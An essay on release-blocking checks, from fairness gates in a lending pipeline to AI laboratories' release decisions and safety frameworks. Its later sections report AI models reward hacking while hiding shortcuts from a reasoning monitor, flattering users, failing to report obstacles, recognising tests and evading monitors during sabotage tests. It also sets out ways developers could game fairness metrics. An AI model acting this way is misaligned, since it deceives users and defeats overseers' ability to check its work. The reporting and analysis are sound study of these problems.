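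Developers who use fairness libraries often struggle with them. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) started with 1,885 candidate repositories and found 204 that actually used one of 13 such libraries. Some developers were only learning, while others were working on legal, business or health-care problems. In 4,212 issues and comments about the libraries, users asked what fairness meant in their situation, which method to use and how to check that a correction had worked. A gate would not resolve these questions, and a developer who doesn't understand why the March model failed may try changes at random until the metric falls below 0.10.

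### When the warning arrives

Facebook and Google have much more experience with static analysis, which uses a program to find faults in source code without running it. Both companies learned that how developers respond to a warning depends heavily on when they see it.

Facebook at first ran its tool, Infer, on one of its apps every night. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reported problems to developers, who fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. The team then ran Infer on each proposed code change and posted the results during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems. Developers said that they were already thinking about that code, and that the warning was usually about something they had just written.

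Google had a similar experience with a tool called FindBugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that engineers rarely visited a dashboard of the tool's findings, which the company introduced in 2006. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog, reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing.

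Neither company ran a controlled experiment. New faults are also easier to fix than old ones, which may explain part of Facebook's jump from almost zero to 70%. Still, the jump is large, and Facebook achieved it with comments that did not block anything. If a well-timed fairness warning got 70% of real failures fixed, the break-even share in the lender's decision rule would rise from 17% to 25%, so the lender would have less reason to block.

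The lender would find it harder to time its warnings this well. Retraining starts automatically each month, and the gap may come from a change in the applicants rather than in anyone's code. But the lender can also run the fairness check whenever a developer changes the pipeline and send that developer the result. In the March case, a cleaning step had replaced missing incomes with zero. Whoever wrote that step could have recognised the problem within minutes on the day of the change, instead of investigating it weeks later.

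### How many false alarms developers accept

Google allows fewer false alarms from checks that block. A check that stops code from compiling must produce no false alarms, and the problems it reports must be easy to fix. A check that comments during code review may be wrong up to 10% of the time. Sadowski and colleagues admit that they chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, though it has worked well. Google dropped a third option, compiler warnings that let the build continue, because developers ignored them.

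Google counts as a false alarm any warning that a developer does not act on, even if the fault is real. For example, one check flagged a formatting mistake, and about once a week a developer complained that it was wrong. The check was right every time, but its message did not explain the rule. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message. The lender's gate could cause the same confusion if its message were only "parity gap 0.13, limit 0.10". The message should also give both approval rates, the number of people in each group, the interval around the gap and a link to the records.

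**Alert fatigue** is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that don't matter. It is a familiar problem in hospitals, where software warns doctors about possible drug interactions. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), extensive research shows that clinicians ignore many of these warnings. One likely cause, HCPLive reports, is that millions of interactions are possible but very few have proven clinical importance. In a pipeline, developers who have learned to ignore 19 noisy checks may also ignore the one that matters.

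Google limits alert fatigue by giving developers a "Not useful" button. If too many people press it for one check, the responsible team turns the check off until its authors have improved it. Each day in early 2018, developers pressed this button about 250 times and reviewers pressed "Please fix" more than 5,000 times. The lender could put the same button on its alerts, but someone other than the developers should decide whether to turn off a fairness check, because developers may press the button when a warning is correct but inconvenient.

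A fairness gate could hardly meet Google's standard for blocking. In the earlier example with 770 people per group, 31% of the blocks were false alarms, three times the share that Google allows even for a comment. Yet blocking was still the better choice under the decision rule, because errors have different consequences in the two settings. Google can usually fix a faulty service easily with a new release, while a false alarm in the compiler stops people from working. A lender's false block often causes only a delay, but an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may never get a second decision. Facebook similarly tolerated more false alarms for security and privacy faults than for minor ones.

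But Google's experience shows that every false block also makes developers less willing to believe the next block, an effect the lender could easily leave out of D, the cost of a false block. The lender should therefore treat the break-even share as a minimum and prefer to block only when the share is well above it. Checks with an exact answer, such as whether the metric file exists and belongs to the right model, can come close to Google's standard from the start.

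Some Google teams have asked for checks that block their own code from being merged. These checks usually enforce narrow rules that the teams wrote themselves and that produce no false alarms.

### A randomised trial of a near-block

The strongest evidence that blocking changes behaviour comes from medicine. Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" in the prescribing software of two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The stop appeared when a clinician tried to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. To prescribe both anyway, the clinician had to take extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy.

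The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which pharmacists intervened. According to Penn Medicine, about 8,826 prescriptions led to 342 alerts. Success meant the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
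| Patients with a harmful delay in treatment that led to the trial's early end | 4 | – |

The near-block made the desired response four times as common. At the rate seen under existing practice, clinicians would have changed course after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the near-block changed roughly 85 more decisions. But four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately received it late, and the university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. The trial did not measure how many of the changed decisions prevented an injury, so it does not show whether patients were better off overall.

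The result applies only partly to model development. Random assignment makes it likely that the alert caused the change in behaviour, whereas the accounts from Google and Facebook cannot establish a cause. However, the trial compared a near-block with a pharmacist's intervention, not with a simple on-screen warning, so it did not measure how much a block adds to a warning. Clinicians also decide within minutes about one patient, while a development team has weeks to work on a model that affects thousands of people.

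Delay can still do harm in a pipeline if the blocked model corrects a serious error in the current one. The lender therefore needs an emergency route, with a named person who can answer the same day. Strom told HCPLive that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, and gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

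### What happens to flagged launches

At Airbnb, a failed check leads to a discussion. Before launching a change to its website or app, a team tries it on a share of users. The team might improve its own metric while damaging another team's, so Airbnb's "guardrails" compare the results with limits on metrics across the company. If an experiment fails, the affected teams review it. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three guardrails:

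- The **impact guardrail** flags an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold, *t*.
- The **power guardrail** requires enough data. For example, the standard error must be less than 0.8 × *t*.
- The **"stat sig negative" guardrail** flags any statistically significant fall, however small, in especially sensitive metrics such as revenue.

The system flags about 25 experiments a month. After review, Airbnb stops about five of them and lets the other 20 go ahead.

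Some of the 20 may be false alarms. An experiment with no real effect on a metric has about a 10% chance of appearing to breach the threshold if the standard error is 0.8 × *t*, the most that the example allows, and each experiment affects many metrics. In other cases the harm may be real, but the reviewers may have decided that the benefits outweigh it. InfoQ does not say how many cases were of each kind. The figures also leave out teams that dropped or redesigned an experiment because they expected it to fail.

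A lender should be wary of copying the second kind of decision. Airbnb's reviewers mostly trade one of the company's business metrics against another, but a lender that accepts a larger approval gap for higher profit is putting its own interests ahead of those of applicants, who have no representative in the meeting.

The power guardrail is easier to adopt. For a limit of 0.05, it would require a standard error below 0.04. The heart-disease gate with 61 patients had a standard error of 0.136, so its developers would have had to collect more data before relying on any of its results. About 310 people per group would meet this requirement. This is only a minimum, because a gate using that many people would still block about one in five models with no true gap.

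### Costs that the pipeline does not record

A pipeline records how many models it blocked, but most of the costs for developers appear elsewhere.

**Waiting time** depends on how often a check runs. The 45-minute test suite in Paul and Nandy's case study hardly delays a monthly release, but a developer trying ten versions in a day would wait seven and a half hours if the tests ran one after another. Facebook aimed to return Infer's results in 15 to 20 minutes because later comments would miss the code review. The lender can run a short fairness check during development and keep the full suite for release candidates.

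**Abandoned experiments** are harder to detect. Suppose a developer wants to add records of rent payments to the loan model. These might help creditworthy people with little borrowing history, but the first version could widen the gap while the team works out how to use the data. If a failure means two weeks of paperwork, the developer may never try. The pipeline then records fewer blocks, which a manager may mistake for an improvement in the models. To look for this effect, the lender can compare how many models developers submitted, and how varied they were, before and after it turned on blocking. It can also leave experiments unrestricted and apply the gate only when someone tries to register a model.

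**Exception requests** take up senior staff time. If two people each spend an hour on every flagged experiment, 25 experiments a month take 50 hours, and at Airbnb's rate 40 of those hours would go to experiments that are then allowed to proceed. Blocking can also shift alert fatigue from developers to the person who signs the exceptions, who may start to approve them without reading them. In the prescribing trial, clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 near-blocks, so a sizeable obstacle did not stop people who were determined or had good reason.

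### Earlier repair and a settled standard

A gate can also save developers work. If they know that a large gap will stop the release, they have a reason to measure it while the model is still easy to change. Developers surveyed by Google considered 74% of the faults caught by the compiler to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found by a later scan of existing code. Sadowski and colleagues explain that by the time code is in use, testing and other methods that take more time and effort than the early check have usually found its serious faults.

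To get this benefit, the lender should give developers the program the gate uses to compute the metric and separate data to run it on. If developers use a different formula or cut-off, their model may pass the check on their own computers but fail it in the pipeline.

The second gain is that everyone works to the same standard. Google once let individual engineers choose which FindBugs warnings they saw. Members of the same team then saw different problems, and colleagues who had not turned on a check soon undid the clean-up of someone who had. Google now allows such choices only for a whole project. A shared limit also protects the lender's developers from arguing about a gap of 0.13 with a manager who wants to launch that week. But the standard may be a bad one, and a limit of 0.10 becomes harder to change once developers have built their work around it.

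Google's engineers make sure existing faults are fixed before a new check starts to break builds, so that old faults do not block developers. They run the check over the whole codebase and send the responsible teams suggested fixes. Of the developers who received one, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively. The lender could likewise measure all its existing models and repair the ones that fail before it turns on block mode. These repairs will take longer than Google's because a program usually cannot write the fix for a fairness gap.

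### When the metric becomes the target

When a release depends on a fairness metric, developers have a reason to improve the number even if the model becomes no fairer. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. There is little evidence on how often developers manipulate metrics to pass fairness gates, but it is easy to show how they could.

The March model needs only a small change to reach the limit of 0.10. The table compares three ways to reach it, using the same 1,000 applicants as before.

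| Change to the March model | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.12 | 848 |
| Approve 12 more people in group B who would repay | 0.10 | 0.08 | 860 |
| Approve 12 more people in group B who would default | 0.10 | 0.12 | 836 |
| Refuse 18 more people in group A who would repay | 0.10 | 0.08 | 830 |

All three versions pass the parity check. The first is a real improvement, which the developers might achieve by collecting better income records. The second gives loans to people who cannot repay them, which shows up in the equalized odds difference. The third helps nobody in group B and harms 18 people in group A, yet both fairness metrics improve. The problem is visible only in the fall in correct decisions, so a fairness gate should also require a minimum accuracy.

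Developers can also get a pass without changing a single decision, by redefining the groups. Suppose the lender checks approval rates by age:

| Age | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 25–44 | 500 | 370 | 74% |
| 45 and over | 300 | 216 | 72% |

The gap in approval rates is 0.14 and the model fails. If the developers merge the two younger groups, the merged group has an approval rate of 70%, the gap falls to 0.02 and the model passes. Leaving out groups with fewer than 250 people would also reduce the gap to 0.02. Either decision could be reasonable if the lender had made it before seeing the results, so a reviewer who looks only at the final definition may not notice a problem.

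A team that can choose its metric could also report March's disparate impact ratio, which passes, and drop the parity difference. Or developers can tune a model to the test set, for example by lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.49 because this happens to approve 12 particular applicants in group B. This uses their knowledge of the test records, unlike retrying until the model passes, which relies on luck.

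The lender can make all of this harder by recording the metric, groups, cut-off and limits before training and requiring someone outside the development team to approve any change. It should also keep a test set that the developers never see. An annual audit with different metrics and finer groups would help catch whatever gets past these rules.

### Judging a model and training it

Developers can also use a metric in training. A gate affects a model only through what people do after seeing the result, while training uses the metric to adjust the model automatically, often thousands of times. If there is a way to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure, training is much more likely to find it.

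Google observed this in a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Such models sometimes learn reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google penalised shortcuts, but in one small run, not used for any released model, it accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

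Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

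A team that monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and took 11 silently. If the second row reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 by the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 taken silently. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen by about a tenth while the total rose by a quarter.

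In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, although two runs are not much evidence.

Despite this example, training on a metric the team cares about can still be reasonable. Das and colleagues found that the most common way to reduce bias in their repositories was to apply fairness constraints during training. An approval gap is harder to disguise than a shortcut because it is calculated from the decisions themselves, while written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what a model does. But a model trained to reduce the gap may have a small gap on the training records and a larger one on new applicants, or it may close the gap in one of the harmful ways shown above.

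If the lender trains its model to reduce the approval gap, it should measure the gap again on data not used in training. The gate should also include at least one measure that the training did not use, such as the true positive rate in each group. For a language model, the equivalent is to have people or a separate program check a sample of solutions for shortcuts, regardless of the model's stated reasoning, and to keep the findings out of the training score. If a team adds every new measure to the training score, it will eventually have no independent measure left for judging the model.

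## Release-blocking conditions at AI laboratories

A loan model has one job, so a single gap in approval rates between groups can decide whether it goes live. Laboratories such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release models that people use for many different purposes. They run many evaluations before a release, and experts often disagree about what the scores mean. Some evaluations can block the release, while others only prompt a discussion or go into a report.

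### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for responses like those users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects other explanations from OpenAI staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed the system message (the model's standing instructions),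 and Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Evidence | Result for the update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations, mostly of misuse by malicious users | No failure reported | Block |
| Hallucination and deception evaluations | Not reported | Mostly monitor |
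| Offline tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good | Evidence for launching |
| A/B test, comparing versions on a small share of users | Users seemed to like it | Evidence for launching |
| Expert testers' conversations with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off | Warn |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None existed for launches | No check |

The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone were enough reason to hold the update, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much.

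OpenAI watched the early results for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system message to reduce the model's sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a great many of them were exposed within a few days.

Under the lender's decision rule, even a vague warning can justify a block. Suppose a bad update does 20 times as much harm as delaying a good one, and a warning alone changes nothing. Blocking is then better if the testers' doubts prove right more than about 5% of the time. OpenAI also had a working model it could keep in service. But experienced testers may have doubts about almost every update, and a laboratory that blocked every update they doubted would rarely release anything.

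### A promise to block without an exact metric

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could block a launch. For hallucination and deception, this was a move from monitor mode towards block mode. OpenAI also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when an A/B test looked good, and began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

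A team could build a simple proxy for sycophancy by asking a model 1,000 factual questions twice, adding a wrong opinion from the user the second time, and counting how often the model abandons a correct answer. If the old model did so in 8% of cases and the new one in 14%, the difference would be about four standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The test would miss flattery and bad emotional advice, but it would support the testers' concerns with a number that managers could not easily dismiss.

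OpenAI did not include thresholds in its promise or say who would apply them, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has kept it. Its later launches provide mixed evidence.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some of the errors came from the grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates. GPT-5.2 Instant still did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant, so whether it had improved depended on the baseline.

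The clearest example of a behavioural block came in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that OpenAI introduced before making Astra models widely available to its own staff as coding agents. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as people intend, for example by staying within its permissions. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards. These measures followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and concern about Astra's hacking ability, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI would stop a public launch over an unpleasant or flattering personality.

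It also has a commercial reason not to. Newgas wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong that when OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic, many users complained and asked for the old model back. Newgas thought that lower usage limits and a botched launch had caused much of the anger, so the episode doesn't measure how much people wanted flattery.

### GPT-6.2: releasing a model with a known regression

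On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user could mistake an incomplete job for a finished one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

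Deception was among the problems that OpenAI had promised to treat as blocking concerns. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception", as does the card for the previous month's update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in 2025, but it did measure deception for GPT-6.2.

Releasing the models did not necessarily break that promise, because a company can fix a blocking problem before launch. Judging the fix would require comparing GPT-6 Astra's omission rate with the new models' rates, both with and without the added instructions. If the instructions brought the rate back down to GPT-6 Astra's, OpenAI repaired the regression for Codex users. If they only reduced it, the company accepted a worse result in exchange for the models' other improvements. In either case, instructions in Codex do not protect people who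 use the models through other products.

OpenAI also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting this plainly and says the adjustment partly mitigated the problem. He is more worried by the unchanged alignment scores. He expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve and the situations they face to become harder, so a constant score would mean that safety is falling behind. The system card gives this argument some support. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves better during tests can pass a release gate and still misbehave in use.

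As in 2025, people who tried the models were less impressed than the benchmark scores suggested. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models ended too soon. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The lender could settle such a dispute by looking up the model's hash in the verdict file. A laboratory that makes last-minute changes also has to repeat its evaluations on the final version.

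At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritise this in upcoming releases (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). OpenAI therefore treated at least some behavioural faults as future work. An awkward assistant is a weaker reason to block a release than one that encourages impulsive decisions, but OpenAI's promise also covered a reliability problem, that of a model stopping early without giving the reason.

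### Frontier safety frameworks as gates

Laboratories have more formal gates for the most severe risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for such risks in its most advanced models. It defines a capability threshold and the safeguards that a model needs once it reaches that threshold. The lender's gate stops a model with a bad score, but under a framework a dangerous model can still be released if its safeguards are good enough:

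```
level = judge_capability(test_results, expert_opinion)
needed = safeguards_required_at(level)

if judge_sufficient(needed, safeguards_in_place):
    release(model)
else:
    hold(model)
```

The company normally makes both judgements itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical, with Critical the more severe. The ratings have risen during 2026:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
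|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

OpenAI has released all three. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The thresholds have therefore mainly determined the conditions of release, though they can also affect its timing. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of the model's hacking ability. A Critical rating requires safeguards even for use inside the company. For Astra, these included encrypting copies of the model and monitoring every task in which it used software tools, with staff on call who could stop the work.

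Judging whether the safeguards are sufficient can be as hard as measuring the capability. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and its other tests found fewer violations of security restrictions than before. Still, OpenAI released a model with a higher capability rating while one of its safeguards was becoming less reliable. The overview does not specify how much further that reliability would have to fall before OpenAI held a release.

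Governments can also influence release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company previewed its plans to the US government and, at the government's request, first released the models to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks, so the release was restricted rather than refused.

### Anthropic's removal of the commitment to pause

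Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. The policy applied block mode to training as well as release. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic would temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

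The policy had some success as a gate. In explaining its later changes, Anthropic (2026) says that it developed better filters for dangerous requests and answers to meet the third level, which deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons. It put that level's safeguards in place in May 2025. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, in effect failing closed.

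On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
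- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to respond, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the higher requirements.** Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which calls that standard "currently not possible".

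Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would defeat their purpose. Its new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic's models did not yet require this in February. Anthropic describes the reviewers' role as public criticism and does not mention a veto.

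Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far. Semafor reports that the update replaces a binary trigger with more flexible responses, and cites an executive who argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That argument is partly about commercial cost, but a rival's release also affects how much harm a block would prevent. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, Anthropic's pause prevents only a month of harm. The pause might even do damage if the rival has weaker safeguards. But every laboratory can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic originally intended its policy to help with this problem by encouraging others to follow, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

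In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that all laboratories' safety promises are worthless, and many expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would greatly interfere with its business. Their strongest argument is that a commitment to pause matters only when pausing is difficult, and Anthropic removed its commitment as the difficult cases came closer. In the company's favour, it made the change openly and before reaching the higher levels, instead of declaring a failed requirement met. But the episode shows that a company can remove a voluntary gate when it no longer wants it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), dated April 2, and its changelog show at least five revisions since 2023.

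### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. The threshold applies if the company either observes or expects this acceleration. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

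This differs from a pipeline gate, where the lender measures a finished model and nobody blocks April's version based on a forecast. It can make sense for a laboratory to act on expectation, because safeguards take months to build and proof may come only after the dangerous model exists. It can also make sense when the evidence for one model arrives after its successor, as Anthropic found with biology.

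Outsiders, however, cannot recompute an expectation as they can a demographic parity difference. A company can be cautious and declare a threshold met early, but the same rule would let it wait if its forecast were more optimistic. Publishing the forecast and the evidence behind it would at least let others compare it with what happened. Since version 3.0 of its policy, meeting a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a unilateral pause, so a false alarm harms the company less than it would have under the old policy, but a correct alarm also does less to protect the public.

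### Fairness results in system cards

Fairness is much less prominent than hacking or biological weapons in OpenAI's 2026 system cards. The September card for GPT-6 Astra has chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability. Fairness, political bias and sycophancy do not appear in any of the section headings in these chapters. The October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna uses much the same headings for safety, robustness and health.

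The closest result in the September card's safety chapter is from a test of harmful requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse in the hate category, though OpenAI says that difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI reports the hate result without calling the test "blocking", as it does its alignment evaluations, or giving a score that would have stopped the release. The test measures whether a model handles hateful requests safely, not whether it gives women and men equally good advice.

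"Not statistically significant" is also hard to interpret without the number of prompts tested. If each model answered 200 prompts and the share of safe answers fell from 95% to 91%, the difference would not be significant, even though unsafe answers had nearly doubled. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had given barely any details about the card's hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

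OpenAI could not easily set a simple fairness limit because it had no approval rate to measure. But a lender that uses such a model to advise customers or assess applications cannot treat the model's release as evidence that it is fair for that purpose. The lender has to run its own check, such as Paul and Nandy's test for biased framing.

### Fewer releases, more judgement

A laboratory's release decision differs from the lender's gate in several ways:

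| | Lender's pipeline | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Number of verdicts | 12 a year for each model | A few major releases a year |
| Evidence | A few defined metrics | Many evaluations and expert opinion |
| Threshold | A number, such as 0.10 | Often a description of a capability |
| Decision | Automatic, unless someone grants an exception | Made by the company for each release |
| Baseline | The previous model on the same test | Earlier models, on tests that often change |

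A laboratory that releases few models learns slowly how often its release process fails. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If one of those five had a serious fault, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 4% to 62%. A lender can test its gate on dozens of old models, but chatbot evaluations go out of date quickly. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable because it keeps changing its graders, data and policies, so it retests earlier models when it releases a new one.

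Published evaluation scores can change after the release decision. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, 19 days after the launch because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. According to Fortune, OpenAI also raised a coding score from 57.7% to 57.9% in later versions of its announcement. The coding change is trivial, but an incorrect score on a blocking evaluation could lead a laboratory to release a model that should have failed.

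Relying more on judgement has benefits. In April 2025 the human testers noticed a problem that the metrics had missed, and a fully automatic gate would have released the update. But the company that weighs such warnings has a conflict of interest. Delay loses it revenue, customers and its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from a wrong release falls on other people, including some who never use the model. The lender can limit the same conflict by fixing its threshold before training. A laboratory whose evaluations are disputed cannot rely on a number to the same extent, so it matters more that the person who can stop the release is not also responsible for the launch date.
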